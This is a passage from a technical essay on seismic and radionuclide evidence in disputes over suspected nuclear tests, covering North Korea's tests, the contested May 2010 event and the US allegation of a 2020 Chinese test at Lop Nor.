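Here v is the wave speed, and θ_i is the angle between the direction to the second explosion and the direction to the station. Δt_0 is any error in the assumed firing time, which is the same at every station. There are three unknowns (the timing error and two map coordinates), so three stations are enough to solve for them. Data from additional stations can be used to estimate the size of the errors.

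Soon after North Korea's second test, on 25 May 2009, Won-Young Kim of Columbia University gathered records from more than 50 stations in China, South Korea and Japan that had recorded both of the country's explosions. He found that the two tests were 2.6 km apart. P waves travel along the top of the mantle at about 8 km a second, so this separation shifts their arrival by up to a third of a second. Kim's colleague Paul Richards presented the result in Vienna a few weeks later, according to *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in Particular Regions* (Schaff, Kim and Richards, 2012).

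Analysts can measure the shifts most precisely by sliding one waveform along the other until they match best, a technique called cross-correlation. A correlation coefficient of 1 means the shapes are identical, and values near 0 mean they are unrelated. The match worsens quickly as the distance between explosions increases. Two Chinese tests about 100 m apart at Lop Nor gave a coefficient above 0.8, but the North Korean tests of 2006 and 2009 gave only 0.2 at MDJ. Kim therefore timed the arrivals directly for most of his measurements.

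*The 12 February 2013 North Korean Underground Nuclear Test* located the third test relative to the 2006 test, whose position was known from satellite images, using records from the GSN and the Chinese and Japanese national networks. The study also compared the records that station MDJ made of the first three tests. All three had a sharp P wave and relatively weak Lg waves (the waves that travel through the crust), the pattern expected of an explosion.

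### Why the yields remain uncertain

North Korea has not released measurements that would calibrate its site, so each yield estimate depends on a curve taken from elsewhere. The table gives the yields implied by two values of the constant *a*, with a slope of 0.75. The lower yield uses the Semipalatinsk value of 4.45. The higher one uses 4.25, which Schaff and colleagues drew from Norwegian studies of the North Korean site.

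| Date | mb | Yield from the two formulas | Published yields (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.3–0.6 kt | 0.5–1 kt |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 1–2 kt | 2–7 kt |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 4–7 kt | 6–16 kt |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 3–5 kt | 6–16 kt |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 7–14 kt | 10–25 kt |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 160–290 kt | 50–300 kt |

A difference of 0.2 in *a* nearly doubles the yield. Depth matters almost as much, because a deeper explosion of the same yield sends out weaker P waves. A common correction subtracts this term from the predicted magnitude:

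0.7875 × log10(h / (120 × Y^(1/3)))

Here h is the depth in metres and Y is the yield in kilotons. With *a* at 4.25, the estimated yield of the 2017 test is about 170 kilotons for a depth of 400 m and about 290 kilotons for 800 m.

Seismic records from distant stations constrain an explosion's depth poorly, so analysts often infer it from the terrain. *Response to So Gu Kim Regarding Geo-Positioning of North Korea's Past Nuclear Tests* (2017), published by 38 North, a website that follows North Korea, explains the method. Analysts subtract the elevation of the tunnel entrance from that of the ground above the estimated location, assuming the tunnel is almost level. An error in the estimated location therefore causes an error in depth, especially under a steep mountain. So Gu Kim, a seismologist, instead estimated depths from the spectra of the seismic waves and got different results.

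Ratios between tests are more reliable because *a* cancels out. Still, Schaff and colleagues describe the 2009 test as about five times as large as the first, while the magnitudes in the table imply a factor of 3.4 without the depth correction.

### The explosion and the collapse of 2017

The sixth test damaged the surface over about nine square kilometres, and earlier tests had already disturbed the ground, so satellite images could not show exactly where the explosion had taken place. Zhao and colleagues located it relative to the 2006 test using records from 255 stations, including open ones.

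A second event followed about eight and a half minutes later, and seismologists needed to determine whether it was another explosion. Zhao's team placed it within 200 m of the first. William Walter's team at Livermore modelled its waveforms and concluded that rock had fallen into the cavity left by the bomb.

The strongest clue that the event was a collapse was its lack of high-frequency energy. An explosion delivers its energy to the rock almost instantly, while falling rock takes longer, so a collapse produces mostly lower-frequency vibrations. The P/S ratio alone would have been less helpful, because analysts had calibrated it to separate explosions from earthquakes, and a collapse is neither. Walter told the Seismological Society of America that the collapse was further evidence of a nuclear test, since it indicated that the explosion had vaporised a large cavity.

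Smaller events on 23 September and 12 October raised the same question. Walter's team found that their P/S ratios matched those of earthquakes. Zhao's team also ruled out explosions but thought that landslides, ground collapse or shallow earthquakes could have caused the events. Walter's team placed them 4 to 8 km north of the test site, and Zhao's team placed them about 8 km northeast of it.

Kim, Schaff and Richards (2018), in *Location and Identification of Seismic Events Around North Korean Nuclear Test Site*, found at least thirteen small events after the test, including the collapse. They thought the others could be called aftershocks, given their timing and position. Walter's team disagreed because of the timing. It had also found some small earthquakes from before the test, but accepted that the explosion might have induced the later ones. Neither team suspected another nuclear device.

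### The radioactive traces of May 2010

The dispute over the 2010 event began when four stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected radioactive xenon or its decay products in air samples between 13 and 23 May. Three of the stations belonged to the IMS, and South Korea ran the fourth, at Geojin near the border with the North. De Geer (2012), in *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010*, reported that all the samples came from air that had passed over North Korea a few days earlier.

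The most striking find was barium-140 on Okinawa, a decay product of xenon-140, a gas that lasts only seconds. Solid fission products usually stay trapped in the rock around an underground explosion, but xenon can escape through cracks before it decays. The barium therefore suggested that gas had leaked almost immediately after a sudden burst of fission. Barium-140 decays into lanthanum-140, and the ratio of the two showed that the fission had happened less than a week before the first detections.

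Lars-Erik De Geer, an atmospheric scientist at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, dated the explosion to about 11 May. The xenon detected at Geojin did not fit a single explosion on that date, so he also proposed one in April. He estimated the yields at 50 to 200 tonnes, according to Scientific American's *Isotopes Hint at North Korean Nuclear Weapons Tests in 2010*.

Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, thought this scenario was far too artificial because it required two undetected tests in the same chamber about a month apart. He wrote in 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (2015) that several radiochemists had nevertheless agreed with De Geer's paper. One of them preferred the explanation of a single explosion and set aside the xenon measured at Takasaki in Japan, where nuclear plants often release the gas.

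Outsiders could not download the underlying IMS measurements, but De Geer had published the concentrations, so others could test his explanation. Wright (2013), in *Low-Yield Nuclear Testing by North Korea in May 2010*, used weather models to trace where the material could have come from. His calculations supported an origin in North Korea and explained the Geojin xenon with one explosion. As the chamber cools after an explosion, iodine condenses onto the rock and stops producing xenon, which changes the ratio of xenon isotopes. De Geer's *Reinforced evidence of a low-yield nuclear test in North Korea* (2013) also argued for a test on 11 May.

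These studies could explain the xenon without an April test, but they still depended on assumptions about how the gas had escaped. Reactors and medical isotope plants also release xenon. The National Interest's *Did North Korea Conduct a Secret Nuclear Test in 2010?* (2015) warned that the xenon background in Asia was getting worse. It said that an isotope reactor planned near Busan in South Korea would probably have masked the gas from North Korea's 2013 test if the reactor had been running then.

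### A search of one open station

If De Geer was right, a nearby seismometer might have recorded the explosions. Schaff and colleagues searched MDJ's records for the five days he had proposed, 14 to 16 April and 10 to 11 May. The records are public, so anyone could repeat the search.

Researchers used the records of the 2006 and 2009 tests as templates and moved each along the continuous record to look for a match. They first tried the 2006 template on the day of the 2009 test, and it produced a clear peak at the right moment, with a correlation coefficient of 0.20. On the suspect days in 2010, the highest value was 0.07. The two templates also gave their highest values at different times, whereas an explosion should have matched both at once.

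The paper used the 2009 template to calculate that any explosion near the earlier tests must have been smaller than mb 1.15 on the April days and 1.39 on the May days. With *a* at 4.25, the formula converts the May limit to about 0.15 tons if the slope is 0.75, and about 1.4 tons if it is 1.0. The paper settled on a limit of "about a ton" for a well-coupled explosion.

They had more direct evidence that explosions of this size could be detected. In 1998, American and Chinese scientists set off ten chemical charges of 1 to 2 tons in northeastern China to study the Earth's crust. An ordinary detector found five of them in the MDJ record without a template.

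De Geer had relied on an estimate that a well-coupled explosion of up to 50 tons could escape detection outside North Korea. That figure applied to routine monitoring, in which analysts look for unknown events anywhere in the country. Searching known dates for signals like those of earlier tests is much easier. The open data therefore ruled out well-coupled explosions of 50 to 200 tons at the known site on the dates De Geer had proposed.

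A one-ton limit would not rule out every test. Full decoupling would raise it to as much as 70 tons, using the Office of Technology Assessment's factor of 70, and that overlaps with De Geer's range of yields. The limit also depends on location, because an event a few kilometres away would match the templates less well. A preliminary simulation by Schaff and colleagues suggested that a distance of 10 km would raise the detection threshold by less than a tenth of a magnitude unit. But Carmichael and Hartse (2016) found that thresholds could rise by up to a whole unit at 4 km or more, which would make the yield limit about ten times larger.

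### The event nine minutes later

In January 2015 Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen reported that a small seismic event had occurred at the test site at 00:08:45 Universal Time on 12 May 2010, about nine minutes after the period Schaff's team had searched. Extending the search would not have helped, because waves from another event reached MDJ at the same time as any signal from this one and hid it.

In *Seismological Evidence for a Low-Yield Nuclear Test on 12 May 2010*, Zhang and Wen (2015) used records from stations in China's Jilin Province, about 80 to 200 km from the site. For each point on a map grid, their method shifts the records to fit that point and compares them with a template. It then picks the point with the best match across all the stations, which was less than a kilometre from the 2009 test. To estimate the error, they scaled down the signals of the 2013 test, added them to background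 noise from 2010 and tried to locate them again.

Researchers studying the disputed 2010 event measured its magnitude as 1.44 from Lg waves. They compared its P/S ratios at their best station with those of two announced tests and three earthquakes, and concluded that it was an explosion of 2.9 ± 0.8 tons.

The Jilin recordings were closed, so outsiders could not repeat the location or the P/S measurements. In *Discussion of a claimed explosion on 12 May 2010 in North Korea*, Richards (2015) told a CTBTO conference that the data were not available for open research. Richards had co-authored the 2012 search, and by the time of the conference his group had found some confirming evidence.

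Zhang and Wen's stated margin of 0.8 tons was too narrow. They had assumed a depth of 230 m, based on the height of the ground above a presumed tunnel. At 60 m, their formula gives about 1 ton for the same magnitude. They had also applied a depth correction meant for P waves to a magnitude measured from Lg waves. Kim, Richards and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea* that an explosion of this magnitude would have a yield of about a ton, but that the true yield could be up to five times larger or smaller.

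The timing fitted some of the radioactive evidence but weakened another part of De Geer's case. He had cited a 12 May North Korean report of success with nuclear fusion as a sign of a test. 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015) pointed out that the state news agency had published the report more than seven hours before the event. It also found satellite images of the site inconclusive.

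### What the open recordings added

In 2015, Ford and Walter, both at Livermore, confirmed the event with records from NECESS, a temporary network of 127 stations in northeastern China. These records were in the public IRIS archive, so the evidence for the event no longer depended on closed data. *Open Seismic Data Supporting the Occurrence of an Event on 12 May* (2015) describes another search of the same archive.

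Ford and Walter also ran a template search of IMS records and found nothing, though the search should have detected an event as large as Zhang and Wen claimed within a kilometre of the 2009 test. Either the event was several kilometres from that test, or any explosion near it was at most about a third as large as claimed. Outsiders could freely check the part of this work that used NECESS data, but they needed permission to repeat the part that used IMS data.

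Analysts could not determine the cause from NECESS data. The network operated only from September 2009 to August 2011 and recorded none of the announced tests, so they had no known nuclear explosion from the same stations for comparison.

Kim and colleagues obtained better records from the Dongbei network, a group of temporary stations near the North Korean border that had recorded the 2006 and 2009 tests and the 2010 event. Kin-Yip Chun, formerly of the University of Toronto, had run the network from 2004 to 2011 and gave them the waveforms they asked for. Kim and colleagues said the new data were now openly available.

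Each set of recordings lacked something that the analysts needed, except the one they could not get:

| Recordings | Announced tests | Local earthquakes | Event of 12 May 2010 | Access when Kim and colleagues wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDJ | Yes | Yes | Hidden by another event | Open |
| NECESS | None | Yes | Yes, but weak | Open |
| Dongbei | 2006 and 2009 | Not yet obtained | Yes | Selected records, from the operator |
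| Jilin stations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Closed |

### The case for an earthquake

The Dongbei records again confirmed that the event was real. Kim's team estimated the odds of chance matches at five stations together at about one in 80 billion. But two location methods, one using Lg waves and the other using the arrival times of P and S waves, placed the event 4 to 10 km southwest of the 2009 test. That location would explain why Ford and Walter's search of IMS records had failed.

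The more important question was whether the event had been an explosion. The team did not yet have earthquake records from the Dongbei stations, so it used records from MDJ of 12 earthquakes and 12 explosions, including nuclear tests and small chemical charges, to calibrate a method for telling the two apart. Between 6 and 9 cycles per second, P waves were on average about 3.2 times as strong as Lg waves in the explosions and 0.6 times as strong in the earthquakes.

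The team combined the ratios at four frequencies into one score:

D = −7.46 + 12.88 r6 + 4.28 r7 − 26.81 r8 + 40.19 r9

Here r6 is the logarithm of the P/S ratio at 6 cycles per second, and the other r terms are defined the same way at their own frequencies. A positive score indicates an explosion and a negative one an earthquake. If the ratio is the same at all four frequencies, the dividing line is about 1.75. The formula classified all 24 events correctly, with an estimated error rate of about 1 percent. A version using horizontal as well as vertical motion lowered the rate to about 0.6 percent.

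The formula identified the 2006 and 2009 tests as explosions and the 2010 event as an earthquake when applied to the Dongbei records. The team then read the P/S ratios off Zhang and Wen's published graph and put them through the same formula, which again classified the 2010 event as an earthquake. The graph let outsiders check whether Zhang and Wen's measurements supported their conclusion, even without access to the closed waveforms.

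The score has weaknesses that its low error rate doesn't reflect. The weights are large and have opposite signs, so an error of 0.1 in the ratio's logarithm at 9 cycles per second moves the score by 4. The team replied that other choices of frequency gave similar results. The formula fitted at MDJ also may not work at other stations. It misidentified two explosions in NECESS records, and a formula fitted to NECESS records misidentified about half of the earthquakes at MDJ. The team attributed the errors to poor records and a shortage of known events.

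Above 11 cycles per second, the event's P/S ratios at Dongbei also moved towards those of explosions but stayed well below those of the two nuclear tests. Kim and colleagues concluded that the event appeared to be an earthquake but said they lacked rigorous evidence. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nukes or quakes?* stated more firmly that the event was "actually just a small earthquake".

Decoupling would not easily reconcile the 2010 records with an explosion. A device fired in the middle of a cavity tends to produce an even higher P/S ratio than one packed tightly in rock, and the ratio in 2010 was low. A device near the cavity wall can produce stronger S waves, but these should be weak at low frequencies, and the Dongbei records did not show this weakness.

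### The dispute after 2017

An earthquake could not account for the radioactive material, because natural earthquakes do not produce fresh barium-140. If Kim's team was right, the fission had some other source, and no known seismic event accompanied it.

*Establishing the case for a May 2010 low-yield, unannounced nuclear test* (2024) reexamined the air sample data. Combining three days of measurements from the Russian station revealed barium-140 as well as the lanthanum reported earlier, which made it more likely that the Russian and Okinawan detections had the same source. The paper also proposed that North Korea had fired a very small device in a steel chamber or a shallow tunnel with a filtered vent. This would help explain an early gas leak and weak low-frequency sound recorded at about the same time, but there is no direct evidence of such a chamber.

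The seismic evidence changed again when researchers used Dongbei network records to calibrate their analysis as well as to study the event itself. *Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence for the 12 May 2010 low-yield nuclear test* (2025) built a reference set of earthquakes and explosions recorded at the same stations and checked the explosions' locations against public satellite images. Kim's team had planned a similar comparison when more Dongbei records became available. The new study placed the event within 2 km of the 2009 test and classified it as a small explosion. It also found that P/S ratios vary with the station, the noise and the size of the event, which casts doubt on applying a formula from MDJ to other stations.

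This weakens the case for an earthquake but does not rule one out. The closer location again leaves unexplained why Ford and Walter found no match in IMS records, unless the explosion was smaller or at a different depth than Zhang and Wen proposed. The new study also supports its predecessor's 2015 conclusion, so an independent group would need to repeat the classification with the same reference events.

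Researchers on both sides now accept that an event of about magnitude 1.5 took place within 10 km of the 2009 test. Open recordings made that agreement possible, and they showed that De Geer's original yields were too high for a well-coupled explosion at the known site. But two teams using Dongbei records have reached opposite conclusions about what caused the event. Access to more recordings may not be enough to resolve this, because nobody outside North Korea has a record of a known one-ton explosion in the test site's rock. Inspectors could look for physical evidence on the ground, but the CTBT does not yet allow on-site inspections.

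## 2018–2026: the allegation of a Chinese test at Lop Nor

China tested nuclear weapons at Lop Nor, in the desert of Xinjiang, until 1996, when it signed the CTBT. The surrounding region has many natural earthquakes, and one close to the site can raise suspicion. Seismologists have convincingly explained a 2022 event there, but not a far weaker signal from June 2020, which the US government attributes to a secret nuclear test.

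### An earthquake near the test site

On 27 February 2022 an event of mb 4.8 occurred near Lop Nor. The Semipalatinsk formula gives a yield of about 3 kilotons for an explosion of that magnitude. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, located the event jointly with past Chinese tests whose positions were well known, and placed it about 25 km northwest of the test site's tunnels.

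The waveforms from central Asia looked more like those of earlier local earthquakes than those of nuclear tests. The team also calculated which forces at the source would best reproduce the recorded waves. The best fit was mostly slip on a reverse fault, where one block of crust rides up over another, with almost none of the volume change an explosion would cause. Earlier earthquakes and nearby landforms fit the same kind of fault.

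Depth was the simplest evidence, because the team put the source 20 to 25 km down, far deeper than anyone could place a bomb. Some P waves travel up from a source and bounce off the surface, so they reach distant stations after the direct wave. At 6 km a second, the delay is about 7 seconds for a source 22 km deep and less than 0.2 seconds for one half a kilometre deep. Records from Alaska were consistent with the greater depth. Alaska and central Asia both have open stations, so other seismologists can check much of this work.

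The two small events in Iran in October 2024 had raised the same question, and the CTBTO likewise regards them as natural.

The best signals from the 2022 earthquake came from stations as far apart as central Asia and Alaska. If the magnitudes are comparable, the June 2020 waves were about 110 times weaker than the earthquake's.

### The American charge

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling (firing a device in a large cavity to weaken its seismic waves) and had been preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations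 as a CTBT signatory. In 2019 the State Department had said only that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018".

China's foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own testing. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries.

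DiNanno's deputy for the subject, Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw, gave the seismic details on 17 February at an event in Washington. In the transcript, Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New* (2026), he puts the seismic event at 09:18 Universal Time and its magnitude at 2.75. PS23, a treaty station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, recorded it. According to NPR, the station is about 450 miles (720 km) from the test site.

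Yeaw said there was very little possibility that the event was anything but "a singular explosion". He ruled out both an earthquake and a mine blast fired as a series of small charges. He urged seismologists in other countries to look at the data themselves.

Some later accounts broadened the charge. DiNanno had spoken of preparations for tests with yields of hundreds of tons, but he did not attribute that yield to the 2020 event. When a reporter asked about the difference, Yeaw said that the 2020 yield was impossible to tell and that he had nothing to add about the larger tests.

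### Two statements from Vienna

The CTBTO responded to DiNanno on the day of his speech. Its head, Robert Floyd, said that the IMS had detected no event on 22 June 2020 with the characteristics of a nuclear test explosion, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding.

On 17 February, the day Yeaw spoke, the CTBTO (2026) said that the IMS had detected "two very small seismic events" 12 seconds apart at 09:18, and gave coordinates for both. Floyd added that they were far below the roughly 500 tons at which the system can identify a nuclear explosion, so their cause could not be assessed with confidence from these data alone.

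Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, an analysis for the Japan Institute of International Affairs, says it is unclear why the CTBTO announced the two events only after its first statement. The statements are compatible, because the first was about events that looked like nuclear explosions and the second about anything detected at a particular minute. But few readers of the first statement would have guessed that the organisation had recorded a signal on the day of the alleged test.

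Governments would not have found it in the IDC's reviewed bulletin either. According to Kitov, the only event the bulletin lists in the region that day is an mb 3.87 earthquake at 10:38.

By the Semipalatinsk formula, a 500-ton explosion well coupled to the rock would produce waves about 30 times as strong as those of a magnitude 2.75 event. A decoupled explosion of several hundred tons could have produced the weaker signal, and the CTBTO's statement does not rule one out.

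### Who could get the recordings

Joseph Rodgers and Joseph Bermudez of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, searched several databases for activity at Lop Nor that day. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, they report finding only the 10:38 earthquake, about 200 km from the site, and call the satellite images inconclusive. Public earthquake catalogues were no help because they list only events that a data centre has already detected and located. A search for anything weaker has to start from the waveforms.

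PS23 is an array that seismologists call MKAR. It belongs to the treaty network, so outside researchers normally need a contract to use its data.

MAKZ, an open GSN station, is also at Makanchi, close to the array. The European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre (EMSC, 2020) published arrival times at both for the 10:38 earthquake. The P wave reached MAKZ 2.6 seconds after it reached the array, because MAKZ is about 19 km farther from the earthquake. MAKZ was therefore working 81 minutes after the alleged test. GSN stations record continuously, so an outsider should be able to request the earlier waveforms in the same way as the Wake Island record of 2017.

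This gives outsiders a limited check on the official account. The 10:38 earthquake was more than ten times as strong as the suspected event and some 200 km closer to Makanchi than the test site is. A signal that is weak even on the array could disappear into the noise on a single seismometer, which lacks the array's gain and measures direction less accurately. If MAKZ shows nothing at the expected time, that would set an upper limit on the signal but would not disprove the array's detection.

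The State Department later released a seismic trace labelled as the explosion, alongside traces of earthquakes. The Lawyers, Guns & Money blog article *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reproduces a post about the trace by Steven Gibbons, who led the study of the 2022 earthquake. Gibbons pointed to another signal about 10 seconds before the one the department had lined up with the earthquakes' P waves, and said the two signals came from a similar direction.

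Gibbons found the direction by comparing arrival times across several sensors, which requires waveforms from an array. He did not say in the post where he got them. A picture of a trace would not have been enough, because nobody can refilter it or recover the other sensors' data from it.

NORSAR, which can use treaty data as Norway's national data centre, also found a small signal from the Lop Nor region at 09:18. The P waves were strong compared with the S waves, as they are for an explosion. But NORSAR warned that a natural earthquake can look the same with data from only one good station. It said it could neither confirm nor refute the American allegation. Ben Dando, its head of seismology and verification, told NPR that he saw no strong conclusive evidence.

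### A search by waveform matching

Kitov, a seismologist who has worked on the IDC's methods, searched treaty recordings with waveform cross-correlation, the template-matching technique that Schaff's team used on North Korean data. Kitov writes that the technique can recover a signal with a tenth of the amplitude of the computer-generated noise around it.

Real noise contains waves from other earthquakes, which can resemble the template, and earthquakes are common around Lop Nor. Kitov therefore required detections at several stations to be consistent with a source near the template event, with arrival times within 2 seconds of those predicted. He gave more weight to stations that often record events from that area.

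He began before Yeaw had published the time of the event and was not sure whether "June 22" was a local or a Universal date, so he processed all of 21, 22 and 23 June, over an area of roughly 780 by 750 km. The program produced 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. Analysts have not reviewed the 30 events, and some may be false. According to Kitov, IDC analysts who reviewed similar lists in earlier trials created 50 to 70 percent more events than the official bulletin contained.

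Twenty of the 30 events fell between 06:00 and 15:00 Universal Time, whereas an even spread over the day would put about 11 there. Kitov takes this as a sign that most came from open-pit mines and other industry. The event at 09:18 also took place during working hours, which is compatible with industrial blasting but is only weak evidence for it, because a nuclear test would probably take place in the daytime too.

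Kitov doesn't report whether any of the 12 events matched 09:18, and his search could easily have missed it. He chose 76 template events from the IDC's bulletin, spaced on a grid of about 1.5 degrees, or up to 167 km. At stations within regional range, an event has to be within several kilometres of a template to match it. Template matching at the nearest and most sensitive stations therefore couldn't detect events in most of the area between the grid points. The bulletin begins in 2003, seven years after China's last announced test, so none of the templates was a known nuclear explosion.

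Records of the old tests would make better templates. Liang cites a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which suggested that such records could let the IMS detect new explosions as small as a few tons at known test sites. This would help only at stations that have recordings of both a past test and the suspect event.

Kitov gives the area, dates and main settings of his search, so other researchers with access to the treaty's data could repeat it. Those without access have neither the IMS waveforms nor the reviewed bulletin that supplied the templates.

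### From magnitude 2.75 to a yield

For a well-coupled explosion, the Semipalatinsk formula gives:

log10(Y) = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 = −2.27, or about 5 tons.

The slope of 1.0 that the National Research Council prefers for small explosions gives a yield of 20 tons. Osugi reports that NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tons. *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (Ford, 2026) quotes Yeaw as saying that the data suggested 10 tons for a nuclear explosion fully coupled in hard rock, or 5 tons of conventional explosive.

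These estimates differ less than they appear to, because a change of half a magnitude unit accounts for all of NORSAR's range. Yeaw did not say which magnitude scale he used, and the formula is valid only for mb. The formula also assumes that the rock beneath Lop Nor carries P waves as well as the old crust of Kazakhstan does. With the Nevada formula, the same magnitude gives a yield of about 36 tons.

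Decoupling raises all of these figures. The largest signal reduction on record is a factor of 70, achieved in a salt cavity. The National Academies expected a factor of 20 to 40 in other rock. Rodgers and Bermudez think Lop Nor suits decoupling because it is built into a salt lake, but Liang notes that China's tests there took place in granite and other rock. Salt at the surface would not help decouple an explosion in a granite tunnel, so a factor of 20 to 40 seems more appropriate.

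SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from a German foreign-policy institute, multiplies the State Department's 10 tons by this range and gets 200 to 400 tons. The multiplication works if the signal grows in proportion to yield. More generally, an analyst should first restore the lost amplitude and then convert the corrected magnitude into a yield. For a factor of 20, the correction is log10(20) = 1.30, which raises the magnitude from 2.75 to 4.05:

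| Method | Well coupled | Signal reduced 20 times | Signal reduced 40 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semipalatinsk, slope 0.75 | 5 tons | 290 tons | 740 tons |
| Semipalatinsk, slope 1.0 | 20 tons | 400 tons | 800 tons |
| SWP, from the State Department's figure | 10 tons | 200 tons | 400 tons |

The choice of slope changes the coupled yield by a factor of four but has much less effect on the decoupled yields, because their corrected magnitudes are close to that of a 1-kiloton shot, where the two formulas agree. Dando's estimate for a decoupled explosion covers the same range: hundreds of tons or even a kiloton.

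All the decoupled yield estimates could be too high, because decoupling's large reductions apply to low-frequency waves, and the factor at high frequencies is only about 7 to 10. Small events at this distance are often easiest to detect at high frequencies. If Yeaw's magnitude came from such waves, the table's two formulas would give a decoupled yield of about 70 to 200 tons.

The yield is not evidence that the explosion was nuclear. SWP argues that 200 to 400 tons strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions used in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. But it reached that yield by assuming that China had decoupled the explosion. Without that assumption, only a few tons of chemical explosive could have produced the signal. Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, made the same point to Science, adding that nothing released so far about the signal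 was unique to an explosion, a nuclear device or the test site.

Yeaw said it was "pretty obvious from the seismic graphs" that the event involved a nuclear chain reaction. Seismograms cannot show this, as his own comparison with 5 tons of conventional explosive implies.

Scaled from Kitov's radius of 20 m for 1 kiloton, a decoupled test of 300 tons would have needed a cavity about 13 m in radius, and digging it would have meant removing about 10,000 cubic metres of rock. Waste rock is therefore useful to look for at a test site, although other tunnelling there could also account for it.

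### Two events, 59 km apart

SWP explains the two signals as an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity it created. Such a collapse followed North Korea's test of September 2017 after eight and a half minutes. Under this explanation, both signals would have come from the same place, but the CTBTO's coordinates for them are about 59 km apart.

The CTBTO published no margins of error, but they are probably large. NORSAR said that only the station at Makanchi, Kazakhstan, had detected the events. Each location therefore depends on one measured direction and one delay between the P and S waves. From Makanchi, the two locations differ by less than four degrees in direction and about 16 km in distance. A small error in the measured direction of a weak signal could account for most of the separation.

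The 10:38 earthquake shows roughly how well larger events in the region can be located. EMSC used 17 stations, and the IDC had 19 P-wave arrivals. Their locations are about 44 km apart, twice the half-length of EMSC's 95 percent error ellipse. Locations for two weak events recorded by a single array could easily be off by more than that.

So the location error allows a blast and a collapse at one point, but equally two events tens of kilometres apart or two small earthquakes on the same fault. Science reports that closely spaced shocks can have either kind of cause. SWP's statement that the double signal fits neither earthquakes nor mining is therefore too strong.

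The collapse theory also fits poorly with the American account. Yeaw described a single explosion. If the earlier signal that Gibbons noticed is the first of the CTBTO's two events, the State Department's trace shows the second event as the explosion, but in SWP's explanation the explosion came first. Decoupling also works best when the cavity wall flexes without breaking, and a cavity that collapsed within 12 seconds may have been too weak to muffle the blast by a factor of 40. A collapse should produce less high-frequency energy than an explosion, so comparing the spectra of the two signals would be a good test if enough of each rises above the noise.

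SWP also places the source beneath the test site, but the CTBTO's coordinates are 130 to 140 km from where Gibbons and colleagues locate the tunnel area. The site lies in nearly the same direction from Makanchi as the two events but is about 130 km closer, so the disagreement is almost entirely about distance.

An error of one second in the delay between the P and S waves moves the estimated location by roughly 10 km. The delay would have to be wrong by about 13 seconds to place the events at the site, which is a large error for a clear S wave. These S waves were weak, however, and an analyst could have paired the first event's P wave with the second event's S wave. That mistake would put the first event more than 100 km too far away, but it would not explain the location of the second.

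### Why the cause remains open

The P/S ratio is the main evidence for an explosion, and it is least reliable when it comes from one station. A fault sends out waves unevenly, so a station in a direction where an earthquake's S waves are weak can record a high ratio like an explosion's. Seismologists normally deal with this by averaging over stations on different sides of the source. Gibbons and colleagues thought that uneven radiation probably explained why the 2022 earthquake was less clear in China, Europe and Australia than in Alaska.

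Noise also makes the P/S ratio uncertain, because the S wave's amplitude is hard to measure when it barely rises above the background. A single weak record also gives no useful estimate of depth, and depth was enough to rule out an explosion in 2022. For the 1997 Kara Sea event, by contrast, seismologists had two open stations in different directions, one of which had recorded earlier nuclear tests.

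There are also few explosions of similar size at Lop Nor to compare with the signal. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), based at a California university, gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for the ten documented tests between 1990 and 1996. Even the smallest was about 140 times as strong as the 2020 event.

The strength of the signal as evidence of a test also depends on how American officials found it. Kitov's program detected about ten events a day in the region, most of them apparently industrial. If officials searched the recordings for anything that looked like an explosion near Lop Nor, they were likely to find something eventually. If other intelligence had already pointed to 22 June at 09:18, a signal at that minute would be much harder to dismiss as a coincidence.

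Yeaw would not tell NPR whether the government had evidence beyond the seismic readings. Ford, who held DiNanno's post in the first Trump administration, thinks it clearly does. He finds the charge highly credible, partly because officials knew of preparations for larger tests and partly because the State Department's June 2020 report already referred to classified information about Lop Nor. These are reasons to take the charge seriously, but outsiders cannot examine the evidence.

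Radioactive gas would be much stronger evidence. Osugi notes that nobody has announced a detection, though a well-sealed explosion might not leak any.

The most useful recordings are probably in China. Paul Richards, who worked on the Kara Sea and North Korean disputes, told Science that Chinese seismologists surely have data from stations closer to the event. The China Earthquake Administration runs a large network whose data outsiders mostly cannot use. Records from several sides of the event could establish its location and show whether the P/S ratio was high because of the direction in which it was measured. China could release these records without letting anyone into the test site, and would have good reason to do so if the event was an earthquake or a mine blast.

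Even if the CTBT were in force, the treaty would limit inspectors to an area of 1,000 square kilometres, equal to a circle about 36 km across. A circle that size could not contain both of the CTBTO's locations, or either one and the test site, so inspectors would first have to decide where to go.

### The Nevada experiment of September 2026

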